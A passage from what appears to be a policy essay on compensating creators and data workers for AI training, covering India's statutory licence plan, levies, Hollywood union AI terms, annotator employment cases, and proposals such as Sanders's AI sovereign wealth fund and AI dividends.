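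The plan has advantages for small companies and small creators. A start-up in Bengaluru could train on any lawfully available text without first hiring lawyers to find its owners. A blogger with one post would have the same right to a royalty as a newspaper, at least in principle. But a novelist who didn't want to license her work at any price would have to accept the rate set by the committee. Nasscom, the trade body of India's technology industry, also dissented, for the opposite reason. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* (2026) reports that Nasscom wanted a free exception with an opt-out, similar to the European one.

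A court ruling has since made the plan harder to justify as a way of enforcing existing rights. On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused the Indian news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* (2026) explains that the court found OpenAI had copied ANI's articles by storing them temporarily for training, but that this was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. The finding is provisional and the case continues, but Michael Geist's *From CCH to ChatGPT* (2026) calls the ruling one of the most consequential copyright decisions on AI so far.

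If the final judgment agrees, a mandatory royalty would charge Indian developers for training that current law lets them do for free. The law professor Scaria (2026) raises this kind of worry in his title, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* Governments can tax lawful activities, so calling the royalty a tax doesn't show that it is a bad idea. But the government would have to explain why the money from such a tax should go to copyright owners rather than to schools or hospitals.

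The proposal has also stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but in October it still hadn't prepared one, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Other countries' choices

Members of the European Parliament want developers to pay more often than the present exception requires. According to AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026* (2026), the legal affairs committee proposed that courts should presume infringement when a developer doesn't disclose its training data, and asked for measures to make licensing easier. The committee's report doesn't change the law, but the presumption it proposes would help the accountant, who can't see OpenAI's training data. The committee rejected a single flat-rate licence for all training, such as India's solution.

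Biga (2026) defends the present opt-out in *The Battle for Data*, which Meta funded. He argues that easier access for developers always means less money for data owners, so lawmakers must choose who gains rather than seek a perfect balance. He also warns that countries with strict rules may miss the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. This is a good argument against making developers negotiate for every page, but a weaker one against a modest royalty, which leaves access open. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, also opposes narrowing the exception for AI training.

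In December 2024 the British government said it preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, which was close to the European position. Musicians and authors objected strongly, and by March 2026 ministers had dropped that preference without choosing a replacement. Australia's government ruled out an exception in October 2025 and asked its advisers to consider whether to set up a paid collective licence or leave licensing voluntary.

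Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Unlike India's plan, the bill would let rights holders forbid the use of their work. Developers of commercial systems would have to pay for the work they did use, with the amount depending partly on their size. Small developers would have many more permissions to check than under India's plan.

### Who pays and on what base

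A levy is a compulsory charge that pays for copying nobody can realistically license one copy at a time. West Germany introduced one on recording equipment in 1965, and many European countries now charge the makers and importers of phones and storage devices. There are still disputes about what the levy should cover. It pays for copying allowed under the private copying exception, and in Thuiskopie v HP, Dutch judges asked whether that exception includes songs that streaming subscribers save to listen to offline (Wolters Kluwer, *EU copyright law roundup*, 2026).

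The Dutch copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a levy on generative AI, arguing that its output can replace human work. A levy on sales would apply even if a developer had trained its model abroad, so it would avoid the problem Getty had in London. Nobody would have to prove that the model had copied a particular work either.

| | India's statutory licence | A levy on AI services |
|---|---|---|
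| Who pays | Developers that train on protected works and sell the product | Companies that sell AI services in the country |
| On what base | Worldwide revenue | Usually local sales |
| Who collects | One non-profit body | A collecting society or tax authority |
| How the money is divided | Among rights holders who register their works | Among creators, or as grants and social support |

Revenue is a better base for a charge than profit when a company is spending heavily to grow. A 1 per cent charge on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $170 million, while a charge on its operating profit would have raised nothing because it made a loss. But a revenue charge is harder on a small developer that has sales and no profit. Customers would also bear some of the cost. If OpenAI passed on a 1 per cent charge in full, the illustrator's $20 subscription would rise by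 20 cents.

Charging developers a share of their worldwide revenue makes sense if one country does it, but not if many do. If 20 countries each took 2 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 40 per cent of it. If each took 2 per cent of local sales instead, the total would be at most 2 per cent of worldwide revenue. India could answer that models trained on Indian writing earn money everywhere, but the rate should then depend on how much of the training data is Indian.

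A similar problem arises if each kind of creator sets its own price. GEMA has proposed a licence under which AI companies would pay 30 per cent of their net revenue from generating music. That may be reasonable for a company that sells only songs. But a general chatbot is also trained on novels, news, code and photographs, and if ten groups each asked for 30 per cent, the total would be three times its revenue. A single collecting body can avoid this, but the groups would then argue over how to divide the money.

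### Who receives the money

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion pays a 1 per cent royalty, or $500 million, and the collecting body divides it equally among ten trillion tokens of training text. The accountant's 2,000-word post would earn 13 cents a year and a 100,000-word novel about $6.70. A publisher with a million articles of 1,000 words each would get about $67,000.

The accountant's 13 cents would probably not cover the cost of sending it. If the collecting body keeps amounts below, say, $10, most bloggers will receive nothing, and it will have to decide who gets their share. The large publisher might be disappointed too. News Corp receives an average of $50 million a year from OpenAI alone, and a company with that much bargaining power may well prefer its own deal to a statutory licence. Writers with several books might earn a little more than they do now, since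 most developers pay them nothing for training.

American internet radio shows how a statutory licence can get money to individual performers. Stations pay a non-profit called SoundExchange a royalty at a rate set by a panel of judges. By law, half goes to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, 45 per cent to the featured artists and 5 per cent to session musicians and backing singers. SoundExchange pays the artists directly, so a record company can't simply keep their share. But the system depends on stations reporting which songs they played, and a chatbot could keep a similar record only for the pages it looks up.

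The division of payments between creators and companies is also disputed in Europe. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not give publishers half the compensation due for photocopying without ensuring that authors benefited. EU legislators later allowed publishers to receive a share.

Belgium's newer law gives individual creators more protection. Authors and performers who have assigned their rights to a producer keep a separate right, which they can't sell or waive, to payment from streaming services and video-sharing platforms. A collecting society claims the money for them. Google, Spotify and several record companies are among those challenging the law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar accepted such a right in principle in his opinion of November 19, 2026, but found that some of the details conflict with the freedom to provide services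 across the EU. He also thought creators must still be able to allow free use.

The Belgian law is not about AI training, but a similar right could stop publishers from keeping all the royalties for training. I think this would do more for individual authors than a higher royalty rate, because a company that owns their rights could otherwise take the increase too. It would still mostly help people whom collecting societies can identify. Professional songwriters and novelists often belong to one, but someone who answered tax questions under a nickname in 2014 probably doesn't.

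A cap on individual payments can spread the money more widely. Britain pays registered authors when libraries lend their books but caps each author's payment at £6,600 a year, so the most popular novelists don't take most of the fund.

Levies can pay for more than royalties. French law requires collecting societies to spend a quarter of their private copying income on cultural activities, such as festivals and training for artists. Senftleben would likewise put the proceeds of an AI levy into funds that support human creators. Such a fund could help the illustrator in Ohio through a bad year even if no developer had copied her drawings. However, she would have to apply for a grant, and a committee would choose who got one.

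## Union contracts, employment law and the status of data workers

The illustrator in Ohio could apply for such a grant, and she owns whatever she draws at home. If she took a job at an animation studio, the studio would own the drawings she made there and would normally keep any fee for letting a developer train on them. What employees and annotators get depends mainly on their contracts and on labour law.

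### What an employer owns

American copyright law treats the employer as the author of anything an employee creates as part of the job. A freelancer usually keeps the copyright unless she signs it away. In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over a statue that a charity for homeless people had paid the sculptor James Earl Reid to make. The charity had made suggestions while he worked, but the Court held that he was not its employee, partly because he used his own tools and studio and hired his own assistants. The charity therefore did not automatically own the copyright.

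Defenders of the rule usually argue that the employer takes the financial risk, and that one newspaper can license its articles more easily than a thousand reporters could. But a reporter who took a job in 2014 was no more likely than the accountant to foresee AI training, so the salary probably didn't include payment for it.

Copyright gives employees even less claim to the way they do their jobs. Nobody owns the order in which an accountant opens a client's files or checks the figures. In the past, accountants who changed jobs took most of this know-how with them, and their old employer had to find someone else who had it. An employer that records an accountant's screen for a year may be able to train a model to do some of the same work, which it keeps when the accountant leaves.

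American law sets few limits on recording what staff do on company computers. European data protection law is stricter. In Germany, a works council elected by employees also has a say over monitoring technology before the employer introduces it.

### Meta's record of its employees' clicks

Meta tried this kind of recording in 2026. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that in April the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. Meta wanted to build agents that do everyday tasks on a computer, and said "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". If an employee spends ten minutes moving figures between three programs to fix an expense claim, the log records each step and correction, including details that written instructions would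 probably leave out.

More than 1,500 people signed a staff petition against the tool. In early June Meta said that employees could pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale's *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026) considered it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (2026) reports that Meta paused the whole programme later that month, after sensitive staff data became visible across the company. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) attributes the suspension to both the protests and the leak. The leak was probably more important, since weeks of protest had won only half-hour pauses and the chance to request an exemption.

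The staff had reason to worry about their jobs. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta had cut about 8,000 positions that spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people. There is no good evidence that the logging caused these cuts, and Meta said it used the data only for training. But an agent that learned to fix expense claims from Meta's employees could do part of their work. The reported concessions were all about privacy. Meta explained the programme by saying that its models needed the staff, but it did not offer them a share of what the agents might earn.

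### Writers won on credit and lost on training

Hollywood's writers already had a union contract, negotiated between the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents studios and streaming services. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the WGA's three main demands about AI in 2023 were that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody use scripts covered by the contract to train it. The studios first offered only annual meetings about technology, as the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* recounts. After a strike of nearly five months, they largely accepted the first two demands.

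The main purpose of the AI terms in the Writers Guild of America's (WGA) 2023 contract was to protect writers' pay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. If it could generate a bad first draft with ChatGPT and hire a writer to fix it, it would save $60,000. The writer might also lose credit and part of the residuals, which are payments for later showings. Under the contract, AI is not a writer and its text doesn't count as literary material, so the writer in this example counts as the first writer, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. A studio must also disclose any AI material it gives a writer, and it can't require a writer to use AI.

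A defender of the deal quoted by LAist argued that "AI generated work is not creative work", so nobody can adapt it as they would a book. The studios may not have minded this principle much, since nobody would own the American copyright in a script written entirely by AI. The contract also lets a studio reject a writer's use of AI that could endanger the copyright.

The third demand failed, and the 2023 deal did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned (Fortune, 2023). The Guild only reserved the right to argue later that such training breaks the contract or the law.

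In 2026 the Guild asked for money instead of a ban. John August, a screenwriter on its negotiating committee, accepted that the studios "own the copyrights", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He argued that writers get a share when studios earn money from new uses of their scripts, and that "there has to be some payment for training and AI outputs". This argument is stronger than a general claim to whatever one's labour helps produce, because it relies on a practice the studios had accepted for decades.

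Under the WGA memorandum of agreement, a studio must tell the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training and, if asked, must meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The duty covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for training commercial systems that are open to the public. A studio has nothing to report under this clause if it trains its own private model on its scripts, or if a developer scrapes its films without a licence.

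Difficulty in measuring contributions doesn't explain the refusal, because the Guild and the studios could have chosen a rate for training in much the same way as they did for streaming. Under the first-year rates in the WGA summary of the deal, the writer of a one-hour Netflix drama will receive about $89,000 in residuals over three years, although nobody works out how many subscribers the script attracted. Another existing residual is 1.2 per cent of revenue from certain foreign television sales. If a studio licensed 2,000 scripts to a developer for $20 million and paid at that rate, the writers would share $240,000, or $120 per script.

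More urgently, the Guild's health fund was running short because health costs had risen and there were fewer jobs. The 2026 deal should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. A union can't hold out for everything at once, and members without health insurance would have cared more about coverage than about $120 a script. But the contract runs until May 2030, so the Guild has a long wait for another chance to set a rate.

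### Actors won control over their replicas

A studio can use AI to make a recognisable actor appear in scenes the actor never performed. The result is called a digital replica in the contracts, and the 2023 agreement between the studios and SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, set rules for making and using one. The studio must normally give the actor 48 hours' notice before a session to create the replica, get separate written consent, and describe the intended use in reasonable detail.

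Payment depends on the work the replica replaces. Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at $1,200, then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her three more days. It owes her $4,800 altogether, plus residuals if she would have earned them in person. The studio estimates the number of days itself, but must do so in good faith. An actor whose existing contract covers those days gets nothing extra. To use the replica in a different film, the studio needs the actor's new consent and must agree a price with her.

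The 2026 deal closed several gaps. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the rules now apply even if a studio builds the replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor. In 2023 studios kept the right to use a replica to dub an actor into other languages without consent, but they will need consent for films that start shooting from July 2027. When a studio uses a replica that somebody else made, it must now pay at least the daily minimum. Studios also can't use replicas to replace striking actors who would have had the right to refuse the work.

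The union got less on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that look human but don't resemble any particular person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood. Before the talks, people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would make a studio using a synthetic performer pay a fund the amount a union actor would have earned in the part. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical.

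The studios instead agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" over both a human actor and a digital replica of one. They must first notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator can award damages above what a human would have been paid. Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. This seems plausible for a film with an expensive shooting schedule, but perhaps less so for a producer who can plan months ahead.

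Actors won no better terms on AI training than writers did. In 2023 the studios promised to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for recordings used to train AI to create synthetic performers. In 2026 they accepted a duty to notify the union of paid training licences and again promised talks, in almost the same words as the writers' contract.

| | Writers | Actors |
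|---|---|---|
| Consent | Can refuse to use AI, but can't veto training | Needed for most replicas, but no veto over training |
| Credit | AI can't be a writer or reduce a human's credit | Not a main issue in the AI terms |
| Pay for replicas | Not applicable | Won in 2023, extended in 2026 |
| Pay for synthetic performers | Not applicable | Fixed payment refused; bargaining and possible damages instead |
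| Pay for training | Refused; notice and talks from 2026 | Refused; talks from 2023, notice from 2026 |

SAG-AFTRA members approved the deal with 91.42 per cent of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so the result is weak evidence of what most actors think about the AI terms.

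Digital replicas of actors are easier to bargain over than AI training, partly because everyone can see whose face is on screen and roughly how many days of work the replica saved. The law also gives actors some control over their likeness. Since 2025, California law has made some vaguely worded replica clauses unenforceable if performers signed them without a lawyer or union. But studios already own the old recordings and may not need anyone's permission to train on them.

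### Other unions

The directors' 2026 contract follows the same pattern. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* reports that directors gained more creative authority over AI-generated footage and more openness about training licences. They also got an employer-funded training programme to help them adapt to AI.

Video game performers went on strike for almost a year, mainly over AI, before SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new contract in July 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes its AI terms as the most notable changes. These terms require consent and disclosure for replicas and let performers suspend their consent during a strike. Actors in commercials obtained similar rules on notice and consent in 2025 without striking, according to DLA Piper (2025).

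French journalists have secured more than any of these groups on payment for training. Le Monde's agreement to share a quarter of its AI licence income with its journalists builds on a 2019 law that entitles journalists to a fair share of what publishers earn when online services reuse their articles. If a publisher and its journalists can't agree on the share, they can take the dispute to a public commission. Hollywood writers have no such law to support their request, so a studio can attend the meeting without offering any payment.

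### Whether annotators are employees

Annotators generally have no union contract, and many are not employees. American platforms usually hire them as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage or overtime and no protected right to form a union. Former workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly classified them as contractors. Both companies rejected the allegations.

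These suits were brought in California, where the law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade of the same kind. A company that sells annotated data will find it hard to show that annotation is outside its usual business. Accountants may have a weaker case than other annotators, because California exempts licensed accountants practising their profession from this test and applies an older, more flexible one to them. Whether correcting a chatbot's tax answers counts as practising accountancy is open to argument.

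Being an employee rather than a contractor can be worth a lot to someone on low pay. Suppose an annotator in California does 30 hours of tasks a week at $20 an hour and spends another ten hours on unpaid training and looking for tasks. As a contractor, the annotator gets $600 a week. If the annotator is an employee and those ten hours count as work, the company owes at least another $169 at the state's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 an hour.

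An EU directive on platform work required member states to have new rules in place by December 2, 2026. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online tasks as well as taxi rides and deliveries, so it could help an annotator in Lisbon. But it applies only to work done in the EU, which excludes an annotator in Nairobi even if the client is in Paris.

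Another EU law, on supply chains, may eventually protect that annotator. From 2029, it will require large companies to look for serious abuses among their suppliers and address them. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the law to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. The largest AI developers could well meet these thresholds. The negotiators also dropped an EU-wide rule that would have made it easier for victims to sue.

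### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Some of the most important rulings on who employs outsourced data workers come from Kenya. The workers in these cases removed violent and sexual posts from Facebook rather than annotating data, but the same outsourcing companies often do both kinds of work. Sama, the contractor in these cases, also labelled disturbing text for OpenAI.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. He alleged exploitative conditions and said that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In 2023 about 185 moderators brought another case after Sama stopped doing moderation and made them redundant. They also alleged that Majorel, which took over the work, had refused to hire former Sama workers. Meta replied that it did not employ the moderators and that, as a foreign company, it was outside the jurisdiction of Kenyan courts.

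In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya took the provisional view that Meta was the moderators' main employer. He reasoned that they did Meta's work on Meta's systems and that Sama was Meta's agent. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything.

The moderators did not have to show that they had made Facebook more valuable. If courts accept Ongaya's reasoning, an annotator could likewise rely on evidence that the developer set the instructions, supplied the software and decided whether the work was acceptable. The developer might have trouble denying this, because it needs consistent labels and so tends to specify the work in detail. It would have a better defence if it had bought a finished dataset from a contractor.

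A successful case could also drive work away from Kenya, because a client that faces large claims there may send its next contract to a country with weaker courts. Kenyan politicians have used this argument to support a bill that would protect foreign clients from such suits. The risk is real, but it supports adopting similar rules in several countries as much as it supports weakening the rules in Kenya.

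### Organising without an employer

Kenyan annotators founded the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, and more than 300 people joined within about a week of its launch in early 2025. Such an association can publicise bad conditions and help members find legal advice, but it can't easily negotiate wages because its members work through many platforms for clients whose names they may not know. Content moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance in April 2025, which makes sense when a client can move work from Nairobi to Accra or Manila.

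Data workers have occasionally won higher pay without a formal contract. In January 2023, after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rated Google search results through the contractor RaterLabs got a raise from about $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50. But such gains are easy to lose. In September 2025 another contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI. Some had complained about pay and conditions, and some believed their ratings were training an automatic system to replace them.

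### Authorship or bargaining power

Arguments about authorship succeeded most clearly in the writers' rules on credit. But the studios first offered only annual meetings, and they accepted a detailed agreement only after a long strike. Hollywood had also tied credit to pay long before AI, so the Guild could defend an existing system instead of arguing for a new one.

Rules on digital replicas rest partly on a claim about whose performance it is, but performers are paid an ordinary day's wage. The Kenyan and Californian cases depend on who controls the work. In both 2023 and 2026, unions asked for payment on the grounds that their members' past work had helped to train a model, and the studios refused. Bargaining power and labour law therefore explain most of what workers have gained so far, while the claim to have contributed mainly affected what they asked for.

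The claim may have had too little time to succeed. Residuals also seemed new once. Because studios must give notice, the unions will learn which of them sell training licences and perhaps for how much. If a studio earns $100 million from such licences before 2030, its writers will have a much better case than they had when the income was hypothetical. The courts could also help. On October 29, 2026, the western branch of the WGA joined its eastern branch, SAG-AFTRA and the directors' and musicians' unions in a brief supporting The New York Times against OpenAI. If the Times wins, developers will need more licences, and the unions will have more money to bargain over.

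### Whether the claim unites creators and annotators

Attribution claims can help people organise because they give strangers a common grievance. A comedy writer, a stunt performer and a violinist can all say that a model learned from their work without their consent, as their unions did in that brief. *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*, an article in the Writers Guild's magazine Written By, places AI within the union's long fight for "a share in the value" of writers' work. Annotators have a more basic use for attribution claims, which is to show that they exist. Customers seldom know about them, so the Data Labelers Association has to make its members known before it can win public support.

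The same claims can also set creators and annotators against each other. In 2023 the writers demanded that nobody train AI on their scripts, but annotators earn their living from training it. Creators who describe AI as theft may come to see annotators as accomplices. A developer could also use annotators' claim that they made the model useful as an argument for paying creators less. Any fixed fund would sharpen the conflict. If a developer set aside $100 million a year for everyone whose work went into its model, paying novelists more would leave less for the people who rated its answers.

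Annotators can also replace creators as a source of training data. Suppose a developer wants its model to write better dialogue and a studio asks $20 million to license its scripts. The developer could instead pay 1,000 people $5,000 each to write new scenes, for a total of $5 million. Each annotator who accepts weakens the bargaining position of the studio and of any writers who hope for a share of the licence fee. Better pay for annotators would make the new scenes more expensive, and at $20,000 per person they would cost as much as the licence. Screenwriters therefore have a selfish reason to support the Data Labelers Association.

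Union members and data workers are often the same people. A screenwriter between jobs may write sample dialogue for Mercor. If a studio licenses one of her old scripts for training, the Writers Guild can at least ask for a meeting about payment, but if she writes an equally good scene for Mercor, she is paid by the hour and the Guild's contract does not cover her.

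## Public funds and dividends from AI wealth

A payment to everyone would reach the screenwriter whether she wrote for a studio, for Mercor or not at all, and nobody would have to work out what she had added to a model. Politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed several ways to fund such payments. Most would treat everyone in a country equally, although some supporters justify them by pointing to the people whose work trained the models.

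### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. Norway and Alaska built theirs from oil revenue, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend.

The bill's findings combine the argument from inherited knowledge with an accusation of theft. They call AI a "public resource" that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", and say that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people".

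The tax would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and other equipment they use, or advanced robots. The company would pay in newly issued shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue 100 million more and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half of the company instead of all of it. From then on, whenever the company issued a share to an employee or an investor, it would have to give the fund one too.

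The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not use special voting shares to outvote it. With half the votes, it could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, and it would usually win other votes because many small shareholders never vote. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. Their job would be to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

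A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the fund would own half of the AI business only. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) questions whether a large technology company can distinguish its AI business from the rest, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. Google, for example, uses AI in its search engine, advertising and office software.

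### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's Senate office promises an initial payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people before the fund's running costs.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, but it does not guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress could use some or all of the money for health care, education or housing.

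It is also unclear how the fund would get $350 billion in cash. Sanders told reporters that it would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If the fund owned half of each company, private shareholders would receive as much in dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion around the time it went public. Its share of the payout would have been $75 billion a year, which is more than its annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

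The fund could instead sell some shares. The bill seems to leave the commissioners free to do this, since it says only that no payment "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, although Roll Call and Axios both report that it forbids sales. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired the bill, assume that the fund could sell shares regularly, and argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that it could do so without weakening its influence. This is true for a while, but if the fund sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent in ten years.

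The payments would also vary a lot. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. That is true of the government's budget, but if the shares lost half their value, the dividend would fall to about $515, possibly during a recession, when people would need it more.

### Whether Congress can demand shares

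Companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which does not discuss the grounds for a challenge. Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) discuss two grounds in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article behind the bill.

The more serious objection is that transferring half of OpenAI would be a taking, not a tax. The US government must pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects taxes. If it had to pay full price for the half it took, the public would gain nothing from the transfer itself.

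Courts look at several features to tell a tax from a taking. A tax usually applies to a broad group and pays for general public purposes, while a taking usually targets a particular owner or piece of property. Courts may also ask whether the government demands something interchangeable, like money. The bill covers a whole industry and would pay for general welfare, which makes it look like a tax. But it demands shares in particular companies and seats on their boards, which are much less interchangeable than money.

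Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that new shares only dilute the old ones and don't confiscate them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case shows that a state can collect a tax in something other than cash. It is weaker support for a federal tax that takes half of a company and a say in running it, because oyster shells are largely interchangeable and owning them gives nobody control of the oyster business. The two professors accept that no court has tested whether publicly traded shares are interchangeable enough to be collected as a tax in the same way.

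The other objection is that the charge might be a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states by population unless it is an income tax. Vermont has about 0.2 per cent of Americans, so it would have to supply about 0.2 per cent of the tax even if it had no large AI companies. No tax on a handful of companies could meet this condition. The bill calls the charge an excise, a type of tax that needn't be divided this way, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect its economic effect to be more like that of a property tax.

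They also did not envision a controlling stake. A smaller, non-voting stake would probably be easier to defend in court, but it would not carry the power Sanders considers essential.

### What the companies have offered

OpenAI proposed its own public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). According to the website corsummit, AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI and a wide range of other businesses. This would be safer than Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies. If AI shares made up a quarter of OpenAI's proposed fund and fell by half, the fund would lose an eighth of its value.

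Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains OpenAI's case for the fund, which is that most new wealth will go to those who "own the robots" as machines do more of the work, so more people need to own them. This argument has little to do with who wrote the training data, and OpenAI can make it without admitting that it took anything.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders notes that Anthropic has suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." He counts the company among those that have endorsed the idea. But Anthropic was "sitting it out" when OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed donated shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Amodei has suggested a basic income and wider capital accounts, neither of which would require the government to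 own part of Anthropic.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a voluntary promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous future profits for the benefit of humanity. The promise costs a company little when it is made, because such profits are unlikely, and companies may agree to it more easily before anyone knows which of them will earn them.

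Suppose a developer promised 1 per cent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the developer would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. If it made $200 billion, it would owe $800 million. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its current revenue were profit. The promise would therefore insure against an extreme future but would not help an accountant who lost clients this year. It would also be hard to enforce against a company that powerful.

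### Charging for words, unexplained abilities or a declared price

The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose an "AI Dividend" in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (2023). Large companies would pay a tenth of a cent for each word their models generate in the United States, and the government would regularly divide all of the money equally among residents. In return, companies would get a licence to train on public data, but they would still have to obey copyright law if a model reproduced protected work.

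At a tenth of a cent per word, OpenAI would pay 15 cents for a 150-word answer about home offices. To fund $200 a year for every resident, models would have to write 200,000 words per resident, or about 550 a day. This seems achievable, but the fee would be high relative to the price of the output. If a developer charges $25 for a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words, the fee would add $750. It would be especially expensive for programs that write long drafts before they answer. A percentage of the price would be more practical.

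Vincent (2026), in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, would tax income from abilities that a company can't trace to data it obtained fairly. Nick Vincent, who also worked on data strikes, calls this a "presumptive commons-rent tax". The tax authority would presume that part of the economic rent from any highly capable model comes from shared data, and the company could lower its bill by proving otherwise. It would work as follows:

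1. The company lists its sources of data.
2. It labels each one, for example as licensed, public domain or produced by its own staff.
3. It provides evidence, such as contracts, that the labels are right.
4. It shows how much it used each source.
5. It shows, by training models with and without a source, that the source really produced the abilities in question.

In Vincent's example, a model earns $10 billion a year in rent, and the authority presumes that half of that rent came from shared data. If the company proves that half of the relevant data was licensed or otherwise properly obtained, the taxable amount falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion.

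This reverses the usual burden of proof, which is an advantage because only the developer has the records. It would also give developers a reason to buy licences. But the plan assumes that a more capable model must have used more shared data. Olmo 3's extra practice at mathematics showed that this is not always true, and Vincent accepts that the assumption might eventually fail. Measuring rent is also difficult when a company like Anthropic reports a loss while its value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars.

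Under partial common ownership, which RadicalxChange discusses, each developer would declare a price for its most capable model and pay a yearly fee based on that price. It would have to sell the model to any approved buyer who offered the declared price. Suppose OpenAI thinks a model is worth $100 billion and the fee is 2 per cent. Declaring $50 billion would save it $1 billion a year, but an approved buyer could then buy the model for half of what OpenAI thinks it is worth.

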